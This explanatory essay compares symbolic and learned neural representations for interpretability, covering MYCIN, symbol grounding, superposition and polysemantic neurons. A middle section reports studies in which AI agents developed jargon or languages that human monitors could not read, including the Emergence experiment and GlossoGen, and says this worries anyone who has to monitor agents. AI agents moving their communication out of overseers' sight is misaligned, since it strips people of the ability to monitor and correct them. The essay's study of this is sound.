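# Why learned neural representations are harder to read and share than symbolic ones

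## What symbolic and subsymbolic representations are

A representation stands for something else, and a person or machine can use it in that thing's place. Researchers who study artificial intelligence or the mind work with two broad kinds. A symbolic representation, such as a sentence, formula or program, is a structure of discrete tokens combined by explicit rules. A subsymbolic representation is a pattern of numbers, such as those inside a trained neural network. The numbers carry the content together, so a single number need not match any concept people use.

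Take the sentence "cats chase dogs". As a parse tree, the notation linguists use for grammatical structure, it looks roughly like this:

(sentence (subject cats) (predicate (verb chase) (object dogs)))

Anyone who knows the notation of a symbolic representation can identify who is chasing whom, check that the verb has a subject, swap "cats" and "dogs" and understand the new sentence, or dictate the whole thing over the telephone. A neural network represents a sentence as a list of numbers, called a vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows one such vector beside a syntax tree for the same sentence. The vector begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763 and has about fifty entries. A reader can copy it, measure its distance from another vector, or feed it back to the network it came from, but can't point to the entry for the subject,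 and probably no single entry represents it.

A representation made of numbers can be easy to read. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a code for pairs of letters in which A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, so that CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3). If the plane is rotated by 30 degrees, CA becomes roughly (2.10, 2.37) and AC roughly (−0.63, 3.10). The distance between the two points stays the same, and a network can undo the rotation with a simple linear step, but nobody would guess from the digits that they stand for letters. Learned representations are hard to read partly because their structure lies along axes that nobody has identified.

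### The parts of a neural network

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons. On a given input each neuron holds one number, its activation. Each connection between neurons carries a number as well, its weight. To compute its own activation, a neuron multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero:

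*a*ⱼ = *f*(*w*₁ⱼ*a*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*a*₂ + …)

With incoming activations of 1.0 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the weighted sum is 0.6. No single neuron does anything more complicated than this. Neurons are arranged in layers: an input layer for the encoded input (such as the brightness of each pixel), an output layer for the answer, and hidden layers between them. A hidden layer's activations for one input form a hidden vector. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that present-day networks can have trillions of weights.

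Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have brought the two closer, then repeats the process many times. For a large language model, the desired output is the next word, or piece of a word, in a real text. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), a paper on modelling the mind with such networks, points out that hidden neurons stand for neither the input nor the output, so nobody specifies what their values should be. This matters for readability because whatever they come to represent is a by-product of getting the outputs right.

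A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in the space of hidden vectors. In the simplest version of this idea, a hidden vector is a sum of such directions. With McCoy and colleagues' figures, "dogs" contributes (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" contributes (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5), and each entry depends on both words. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. A network that tells them apart must also encode which word fills which position. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks do this with something close to a tensor product, which multiplies a word's vector by a position's vector.

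### Symbols and subsymbols

Smolensky's paper defines a symbol by two conditions. A symbol refers to something outside the system, and the system handles it as a token, by operations such as copying, comparing and inserting it into a larger structure. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, use the word more widely, for any mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, including a sports mascot. Smolensky's second condition excludes the mascot because there are no rules for what follows from combining mascots.

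Subsymbols are the activations of individual neurons, which together make up symbols and are used only in arithmetic. A symbolic model represents a thing with one token, while a subsymbolic model represents it with a pattern of activation across many neurons. Each neuron takes part in many such patterns.

Smolensky illustrates subsymbolic representation with a cup of coffee, an example suggested by Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of the approach. Subtracting a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee gives its representation of coffee. If, for simplicity, single neurons stand for things like "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain", all three remain active after the subtraction. The last one shows that the pattern represents coffee as found in a cup, and starting from a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. The network therefore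 has a family of overlapping coffee patterns, similar enough to have similar effects, whereas the word "coffee" is the same six letters in every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry reports a related test, due to the philosopher van Gelder. Writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", but a vector for the sentence need not contain any such part, even if a suitable calculation can extract the information about John from it.

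Subsymbols differ from symbols in how they are processed as well as in being smaller. Rules that respond to structure operate on symbols, while numerical functions operate on subsymbols. Size alone is not enough to distinguish them. The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out, in a commentary printed with Smolensky's paper, that phonology is thoroughly symbolic even though it builds words out of sound units that speakers never consciously notice. Some subsymbols can be described in words, though not as everyday concepts. In a network for English past tenses that Smolensky discusses, the verb "go" is a pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

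### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky then makes a claim about the mind's "intuitive processor", by which he means whatever is responsible for perception, practised movement, fluent speech and other skilled performance. He hypothesizes that this processor is a subsymbolic network, and that complete, formal and precise descriptions of it are generally tractable only at the level of individual units, below the concepts people consciously use. People can still describe such a system in everyday terms if they accept a description that is incomplete, qualitative or approximate.

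A small network that Smolensky built with a colleague, Riley, illustrates his point. It answers questions about one electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change if a certain resistance goes up. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it provably reaches the right answer, as though someone had written Ohm's law inside it. Given contradictory data, it breaks the law but satisfies as many of its constraints as it can. Given too little time, it may settle on a wrong answer. "The network obeys Ohm's law" is therefore a good summary under ideal conditions but false as a full account. Smolensky compares the relation between the summary and the full account to that between Newtonian and quantum mechanics.

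Antony and Levine thought this position unstable. They argued that if the symbolic structure one sees in a network helps to cause its behaviour, the network merely implements a symbolic system. If it does not, the symbolic explanation is, in their word, "fantasy", however well it predicts. Smolensky replied that physics has the middle position they deny, since Newtonian laws follow approximately from quantum ones in certain conditions and really do explain things there. His reply seems to show that the position is coherent, but no argument of this sort can settle how good the approximation is in a given network.

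The hypothesis is also narrower than it can sound. It exempts conscious rule-following, which Smolensky expects ordinary concepts to describe accurately. It concerns whether a conceptual description is tractable, and he told his critics that whether one exists in principle was not the issue. He set out to formulate the position and said he would not argue for its scientific merit. The hypothesis is about human intuition, and the evidence on whether it extends to today's language models is still coming in. A paper by McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, reports close symbolic approximations to the vectors of several such models.

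### Why mutual simulation settles nothing

Smolensky argues that the distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic representations holds even though ordinary computers can run neural networks and a network can be wired to mimic a computer's circuits. His argument depends on what the symbols in a simulation refer to. A program that simulates a network contains symbols, such as a variable *w*4117 with the value 0.032, but that variable refers to a weight. Nothing in the program refers to a cat, and someone who understands every line could still not know how the network tells cats from dogs.

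Conversely, a network can be wired to execute a grammar program. Its behaviour can then be described exactly in the grammar's terms and predicted without considering the neurons, so Smolensky counts it as an implementation of a symbolic system. He classifies a system by the level at which a complete and exact account of it can be given, and the possibility of simulation does not change that level.

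### Four contrasts that get mixed in

The contrast between discrete and continuous values is the easiest to confuse with this one. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on light-based hardware, characterises symbolic AI by discrete variables and deterministic rules. Yet there are symbolic programs full of real numbers. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, show one in ProbLog, a logic language, where the line "0.1::burglary" gives a burglary a probability of 0.1. Conversely, some networks have neurons that take only the values 0 and 1. Smolensky argues that these are still quantities to multiply and add, unlike the TRUE and FALSE that a program tests in order to choose its next step. (He does think that continuous mathematics gives the most powerful analysis of networks, so for him the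 two contrasts run close together.)

A local code represents each concept with one neuron, while a distributed code uses a pattern across many. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text, represented vowels and consonants as two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, with no single neuron for either. "Distributed" and "subsymbolic" differ in meaning, though they are often treated as synonyms because training usually produces distributed codes. For example, a network with one neuron per word, and weights for how strongly words are associated, is local but still works by arithmetic. It is partly symbolic because its units mean what words mean, and partly subsymbolic because it computes with weights and has no rules for combining words into sentences.

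People usually write symbolic representations by hand and machines usually learn subsymbolic ones, but this difference does not define the two. Marra and colleagues' survey covers systems that learn an entire logical theory, and the circuit network above learned nothing, because its designers built the expertise in. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) follows common practice in using "neuro" for data-driven methods and "symbolic" for predefined symbols and rules.

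Finally, the symbolic/subsymbolic distinction is separate from the one between software and hardware. In *Looking forward* (2025), linguists remark that current language technology runs on numerical calculations where one might have expected symbols. But a computer running a grammar also runs on voltages. The editor of the journal that published Smolensky's paper suspected that "symbolic/subsymbolic" was the software/hardware distinction under another name. Smolensky replied that the terms refer to two approaches to modelling, and that one can describe a model of either sort at several levels. Griffiths and colleagues likewise use symbolic systems to describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, and subsymbolic processes to describe how it solves it, and neither description is about hardware.

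### Some hard cases

A vector with one slot per word is symbolic, although it looks subsymbolic. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, "cats" might be a 1 in slot 812 and a 0 everywhere else. Each slot stands for one word, so the vector is just another way to write the word. The sum of the vectors for the words in a sentence still shows which words occurred, but not their order. This sum is a poor example of a symbolic representation because it has tokens but no structure.

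A word embedding replaces those slots with a few hundred learned numbers. Word2Vec, a widely used set of embeddings, has 300 for "airplane". Silver and Mitchell report that the similarity between two words' Word2Vec vectors correlates highly with the similarity between the brain activity patterns the words evoke, so the numbers, taken together, evidently carry something about meaning. An embedding is subsymbolic even though it sits in a table with a word beside every row, because the word labels the whole vector and doesn't explain what an individual number, such as the 217th, represents.

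A decision tree reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree for loan applications might test whether income is above 31,400 and, if so, whether debts are below 9,000. An algorithm, rather than a person, may pick the tests and thresholds from data, and the thresholds may then be any numbers. The tree is still symbolic, because its tests are discrete tokens and an explicit rule determines which test comes next. How much a reader learns from the tree depends on the data. If the same algorithm is applied to photographs, it produces tests such as whether pixel 3,041 is brighter than 0.42. Anyone can follow such a tree without learning much about photographs.

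The last case is a rule whose predicates have no meaningful names, such as "if G1(x) and G2(x), then G3(x)". Nothing is formally wrong with such a rule. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025), symbols get their values from an interpretation, which is a function separate from the formulas, so the letters chosen for a symbol don't matter. Marra and colleagues give a short logic program in which an earthquake or a burglary sets off an alarm. Mary calls if there is an alarm and she hears it, and the same goes for John. If the program's seven propositions are renamed G1 to G7, a machine can still prove that Mary calls by the same steps, but a reader can no longer tell that the program is about burglaries.

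### What "hard to read" can mean

A complaint that some representation is hard to read may concern any of four tasks:

- inspecting, which is finding out which parts of the representation led to a given output, and how;
- naming, which is putting into words what a part stands for;
- editing, which is changing one piece of the content while the rest stays as it was;
- sharing, which is getting content to another person or system in a form that they can use.

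A representation can be easy to inspect and edit but impossible to name. The rule about G1 and G2 is an example, since it is easy to read and one can work out on paper what deleting a condition would do. Every activation in a neural network can be printed to the last digit, but there is no account of them short enough for a person to follow. Changing a weight is also easy, but each weight contributes to many patterns, so the change is unlikely to affect only the intended one.

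The comparison with symbols is least straightforward for sharing. Anyone with the file can copy a whole network exactly, but it is hard to pass on just one thing the network has learned, whether to a person or to a second network whose features lie along different directions. Silver and Mitchell regard symbols primarily as communication tools, and Smolensky counts public access among the main advantages of knowledge expressed in language. Both accounts depend on the recipient already knowing the notation and what its terms refer to.

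## What makes symbols readable and shareable, and when they are not

Smolensky starts from science, where people have to be able to use one another's results. He lists three properties that knowledge gains when people express it in sentences or formulas and draw conclusions from it by explicit rules. First, many people can access it. Second, different people, or the same person at different times, can reliably check whether a conclusion follows. Third, drawing conclusions takes very little experience with the subject, so novices can start by following instructions and gain experience as they go. A nation's laws and an organisation's procedures need much the same properties, because they can't depend on any one person's knowledge.

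In Smolensky's account, people follow such instructions with a "conscious rule interpreter", and cultural knowledge is the program it runs. A student uses it when solving a mechanics problem by following a list of steps. An ordinary computer follows the same kind of instructions, but faster and without mistakes.

Expert intuition has none of the three properties. A chess master's sense that a position is bad isn't open to anyone else, isn't completely reliable, and took years of games to acquire. Smolensky rejects the traditional assumption in symbolic AI that experts still follow rules like the novice's, only unconsciously. He reports that connectionists found programs built on this assumption too brittle to model real expertise, and thought it impractical to put something like common sense into rules. If he is right, written rules are made for other people to use and don't record what goes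 on in the expert's mind.

### A rule and its trace

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, is the standard example of knowledge in this form. It advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. Its makers had drawn several hundred rules out of specialists, which took a great deal of time, and its advice later compared well with that of experts. One of the rules runs roughly as follows:

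IF the organism's gram stain is negative, and its shape is a rod, and it grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

A gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, with 1 for certainty. Another rule gives 0.7 for *Bacteroides* when the culture comes from a normally sterile site, such as the blood, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut. Suppose that both rules apply to an invented patient. The reasoning then goes like this:

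1. The laboratory reports a negative stain (certainty 1.0), a rod shape (0.8, because the slide was poor) and growth without oxygen (1.0).
2. A set of conditions is only as certain as its weakest member, here 0.8, so the stain rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
3. The doctor is sure of the facts about the gut and the blood, so the gut rule contributes its full 0.7.
4. The second contribution closes 70% of the gap that the first left open: 0.48 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.844.

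A doctor could inspect MYCIN's reasoning while using the program. Typing WHY in response to a question made MYCIN print the rule that would use the answer, and typing HOW made it print the rules behind a conclusion.

Somebody who has never met the patient, the doctor or the programmers can redo the arithmetic on paper. They can also dispute a number and work out how much the change matters. If a microbiologist thinks 0.6 is too generous and prefers 0.4, the stain rule contributes 0.32 and the total falls to 0.796, which would hardly change the treatment. If a better slide shows that the organism is round, the stain rule no longer applies and the total is 0.7. People can also reuse the rule on its own in a lecture, an examination question or another program. The machinery that applied the rules was reusable too. MYCIN's makers removed the medical rules from it, and other developers added rules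 about lung disease.

The trace doesn't include the reason for the 0.6, though. A reader learns that a specialist judged the evidence to be that strong, but would have to ask the specialist why.

All of this depends on three conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold. They are easy to overlook because a doctor reading MYCIN's rules already meets them. The reader and the author must understand "gram stain" the same way. The entry labelled "gram stain" must hold the result of a gram stain, not something a programmer hoped would serve instead. And the reader must be able to take in the reasoning as a whole, which is easy with two rules.

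### When the reader doesn't share the vocabulary

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence released a report on simulated worlds inhabited by AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and can act on their own. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes eight worlds with ten agents in each. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth ran on a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news. The researchers watched them for 16 days, although the world that ran on Grok collapsed on the fourth day.

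The agents coined expressions without being told to. In the GPT world, "clean null" came to mean a verified absence of any signal, treated as evidence in itself. In the Claude world, "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name to it. The researchers could work out both meanings, with 863 uses of the first phrase and 1,065 of the second to study. They could not work out others, such as "mouthless action-change" and "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted".

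The second of those phrases has few faults as symbolism. All its words are in the dictionary (demurrage is a charge for delay, or for holding on to money), and its grammar is plain enough for a reader to identify the two things added together and the thing they equal, and to swap them about. But the reader doesn't know how the agents used the words. Because the words are familiar, an outsider may misunderstand the phrase without noticing, whereas a rule about G1 and G2 would at least look unintelligible.

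How much of the agents' talk was opaque depends on who was reading. Fernández de Lis reports that the share of messages the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world within the first days, and passed 40% in the Claude world. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, a Russian-language article whose reporters studied the full report, gives 40%, 35% and 30%. The higher figures may be early peaks and the lower ones averages, but neither article confirms this. More importantly, The Insider reports that these numbers came from other language models, not human readers. The models judged whether a technically trained observer could recover the general sense of each message.

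Coining phrases did not by itself make the messages opaque. According to The Insider, the agents' most repeated phrase, "ledger remembers who", came from the Mistral world, where they used it nearly 5,000 times as a reminder that past deeds stay on record. Yet Fernández de Lis puts that world's opacity below 5% for almost the whole experiment. A metaphor does little harm to readability if an outsider can guess its meaning. Messages seem more likely to become opaque when one sentence contains several coinages, as when a Claude agent wrote of a paper that had eaten three cold hands and grown more honest each time. "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the sentence presumably meant that three reviews had improved the paper.

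Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes the Naming Game, a family of models in which agents meet in pairs, propose names for a thing and adjust to what they hear. No agent leads or sees the whole group, but the group can still settle on one name. He and Damon Centola tried this with people in 2015, pairing participants to name the same face and paying them when the names matched. In well-mixed groups, everyone came to use the same name, while in groups with more restricted contacts, different local names could persist. Agents that meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and have to coordinate can save effort by shortening a common expression. They can read the short form because they remember those exchanges, but an outsider who missed them may not be able to.

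Baronchelli also warns against the more dramatic headlines. The study is a preprint, and because Emergence ran each world once, nobody knows how regularly such jargon appears. The study does not show that the agents invented a whole new language or deliberately hid anything. Their motives hardly matter for readability, because the researchers had every message in full, in discrete symbols, and still could not follow all of them.

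### When labels don't match what they name

A reader who knows what a word means can still misunderstand a system that does not use the word that way. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained of what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND and comes to believe, because of the name, that the program understands something. McDermott proposed calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

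Renaming a program's symbols separates what the program does from what the reader infers from the names. In the burglar-alarm program, renaming left the reader unable to tell what the program was about. Renaming UNDERSTAND may remove no real information, because only the name connected the procedure with understanding. Before the renaming, however, the two programs look equally readable.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked what could connect a symbol to its object if a formal system handles symbols purely by their shapes. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters and never to a meaning. He answered that some symbols must rest on a capacity to pick out the things themselves through the senses, and that further symbols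 can then build on those. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn to recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one.

In the zebra example, four words can give someone a new category, provided that they can already recognise horses and stripes. MYCIN could not recognise rods or stains. A technician looked down a microscope and typed in the result, so laboratory staff and their training connected the words in the rule to actual bacteria. This qualifies Smolensky's point about novices, because a beginner can apply the *Bacteroides* rule correctly on the first day only if someone with experience has read the slide.

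John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He argued that a diagram with arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet pavement" seems much easier to understand than a neural network mostly because of the words in its boxes. Nothing in the diagram's mathematics ensures that the box marked "rain" tracks rain. If someone wrote "rain" beside a neuron, a careful reader would want evidence that the label was correct, and the labels in a logical model need the same evidence.

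Several people objected. One argued that engineers choose the boxes in a hand-built model and can define how each relates to the input, so the labels have a basis. Wentworth replied that even in large programs written entirely by people, variables drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. He agreed that the problem is much worse in machine-generated structures of the same size. But he thought a fair comparison had to involve such structures, since nobody could write by hand a logical model that does what deep networks do.

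A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, made a different objection. He cited work that approximates neural networks with decision trees, and argued that being able to trace a decision back through the tree is already an advantage over the network. Another participant suggested that one side was discussing how a model's parts produce its output, while the other was discussing whether the labels on those parts are right.

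That suggestion seems correct, and MYCIN shows why the visible path is useful even when the labels are in doubt. Suppose a programming error has swapped the entries for stain and shape between two patients. MYCIN would print a tidy explanation of a false conclusion, with no sign of the error. But the explanation would list three conditions that somebody could check against the laboratory's records, and two of them would not match. Even with the conditions renamed G1, G2 and G3, the trace would show which entries the conclusion depended on. So Wentworth is right that a path gives no assurance about labels, but it does give a short list of entries to check, which printing all the activations of a network does not.

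### When nobody can survey the whole

However, symbols are readable only when the list of places to look is short, and using symbols doesn't guarantee that. Someone in the same discussion guessed that a decision tree approximating GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, would not be very interpretable either. A person could trace any single decision back through the branches, but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it.

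In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton explained that, in one sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. By that standard, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently transparent, and a long enough rule list is less transparent than a compact neural network. At ten seconds a rule, a person would need about 28 hours to work through a list of 10,000 rules for one decision, but could run a network of a dozen neurons with a calculator in a few minutes. Readability is therefore a reason to use rules for high-stakes decisions only when the list is short.

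The extreme case comes from mathematics. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

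A list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured, and anyone can check it against the triples. To prove that no colouring exists beyond that, Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and turned each triple into two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5, the conditions are that at least one is red and at least one is blue. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ colourings, too many to try, so a program split the problem into about a million cases and refuted each. Most lines of the resulting proof add a condition, and a simple mechanical test confirms that each addition could not have made a solvable problem unsolvable. The proof ends in a contradiction, so no colouring exists.

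That sequence takes up about 200 terabytes. If each byte were one character, a person reading 25 characters a second without sleep would need roughly a quarter of a million years to finish it. Its length is its only flaw as a symbolic representation. The vocabulary is whole numbers and two colours, every variable has exactly its defined meaning, and any one line is easy to understand. A computer can check the whole proof, and other people can check it with their own programs, so it has an unusual degree of the reliability that Smolensky wanted. But no mathematician can learn from it why the limit is 7,825.

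A symbolic structure can be long and still be readable. A country's laws are also too long for one person to read, but lawyers can work with them because titles, chapters and defined terms let them ignore nearly everything that doesn't bear on a case. Programmers similarly call a sorting procedure without rereading it. Both rely more on headings and names than someone who reads everything, so this works only as far as those labels are accurate. The triples proof has no intermediate parts with names that mean anything to a mathematician.

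### What advantage symbols keep

How readable a representation is depends on who is reading it and for what task. The triples proof lets a checking program confirm the theorem but doesn't help a mathematician understand it. A doctor can use MYCIN's rule to dispute a diagnosis, but a reader who has never heard of a gram stain can only check the multiplication.

Symbols can be shareable among machines without being readable to people. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents worked on an emergency-response task in which each agent knew different things and messages had a limited budget. Under the right conditions, including a stage for reviewing what had gone wrong, capable models developed new non-English languages. The paper describes these languages as inscrutable and a worry for anyone who has to monitor the agents. But the languages had productive rules for forming words and sentences,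 and new agents could learn them, including some models too weak to create such a language themselves.

Symbols are often easier to read than learned numbers, but the usual claim that only symbols are readable is too simple. Much of their advantage comes from the many people who already know how to read them. Schools teach English, algebra and the names of bacteria to millions of people, while nobody grows up learning the hidden vectors of a particular network. The rest comes from their structure. When the conditions hold, people can see from an explicit rule what a conclusion depended on, and they can share a single piece of knowledge without the rest of the system.

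John McCarthy, a founder of AI who favoured logic, put this last point to Smolensky in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987), a commentary on Smolensky's paper. His example was NETtalk, a pronunciation network with some 20,000 weights. An English speaker who is told that the letter Q stands for the sound "ch" in the official romanisation of Chinese can use the fact immediately when reading a Chinese name aloud. McCarthy doubted that people do this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections in the brain, and asked how a system like NETtalk could use such a fact as quickly. NETtalk had no way to take in a sentence. A present-day language model can apply the rule about Q as soon as a user types it in, with no change to its weights, but it still receives the fact as a sentence.

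## Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

A language model converts a user's sentence, such as McCarthy's fact about Q, into activations and works with those numbers from then on. The activations would be fairly easy to read if each neuron stood for one concept. Someone could label every neuron, check the labels once, and then note which neurons were active.

Some neurons do stand for one concept. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected language networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

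Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread in large language models.

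Neurons like these could arise in two ways. The network may have enough neurons for all its features, but represent the features as directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Or it may store more features than it has neurons, so that some features have to share neurons. The right rotation would give every feature its own coordinate in the first case, but no rotation can do so in the second, because there are more features than coordinates.

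### Features at an angle to the neurons

If a layer has two neurons and the network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1), the first neuron means cat and the second means dog. A neuron in the next layer that detects dogs needs weights of 0 and 1.

If we now rotate both vectors by 30 degrees, the cat becomes (0.87, 0.50) and the dog becomes (−0.50, 0.87), so neither coordinate means cat any more. Changing the dog reporter's weights to −0.50 and 0.87 compensates for the rotation. It then computes 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the dog and −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 for the cat, as before. The same adjustment works for any other angle. Training corrects a network's outputs, and these are the same at every angle, so the error is no lower at the angle where each coordinate stands for one concept.

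This freedom exists wherever only linear steps (multiplications and additions) lie between the layer that writes a vector and the layer that reads it. The main example is the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Each layer reads from this running vector and adds to it. In principle, one could rotate the vector, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and get the same model. In practice, its axes are not completely arbitrary. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) cites earlier findings that trained models weakly favour some of them.

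The freedom mostly disappears when a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The original dog, (0, 1), stays the same, but the rotated dog, (−0.50, 0.87), becomes (0, 0.87). The dog reporter now gives 0.75 instead of 1, and a cat reporter with the matching weights gives 0.43 instead of 0. The network could avoid these errors by adding 1 to both neurons before ReLU and subtracting it afterwards, but then neither neuron would ever be negative and ReLU would have no effect. Without nonlinear steps, a network of any depth can do no more than a single layer.

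There is some reason to expect the neurons just after a nonlinearity to be more meaningful than the entries of the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks for language models as the directions that sparse autoencoders extract. An explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of neurons therefore need not involve more parts. This helps with tracing a computation, but even when only a few neurons are involved, people may still be unable to say what each one represents.

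### More features than neurons

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the other arrangement, superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their small network takes a list of feature values *x*, squeezes it into a shorter hidden vector *h*, and tries to restore the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Each column gives its feature's direction in the hidden layer. *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying the hidden vector by it measures how far that vector points along each feature's direction. *b* is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between *x*′ and *x*.

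In an example with three features and two neurons, the features' directions point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and *b* is 0.

| Active features (each at strength 1) | Hidden vector | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

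When only A is active, the outputs for B and C are −0.5 before the ReLU because A's direction points partly away from theirs. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. When A and B are active together, each cancels half of the other, and both outputs are 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel completely, and the output is the same as for an empty input. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first is nonzero for all three features and the second is nonzero for B and C.

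Whether this works well depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then none is active on about 86% of inputs, exactly one on about 13.5%, and two or more on only 0.7%. If the network instead gave A and B a neuron each and dropped C, it would fail whenever C occurs, on 5% of inputs.

Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability *p*. Packing all three features into two neurons gives an average squared error of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If the network instead drops C and always guesses its average value, the error is *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 5%, the errors are about 0.004 for packing and 0.048 for dropping C, which is about twelve times as large. Packing works well for rare features because they seldom interfere with one another. The two errors are equal when *p* is one third, and for more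 frequent features it is better to drop one.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved in much this way. In one experiment, a network had two neurons to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

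In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. ReLU does not remove positive numbers, so the network has to cancel these with the bias *b*. Setting *b* to −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to zero but also lowers the active feature's own reading to 0.69. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general tradeoff of superposition, in which the network suppresses rare, small errors by shrinking the values it should preserve.

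Separating features that share a neuron depends on a nonlinear step. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one feature pushes a neuron's value up and another pushes it down. ReLU can separate them because a positive value means one feature and a negative value means the other. The share of variation that ReLU fails to recover shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer, whereas a purely linear readout never recovers more than half of the variation.

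Most features of text are rare in the required sense. Few paragraphs are about giraffes, and hardly any are about both giraffes and HTTP requests. But unlike the toy model's features, real features don't occur independently, so the toy model's geometry is only a rough guide to the arrangements that training would favor in a language model.

### How many directions a large layer can hold

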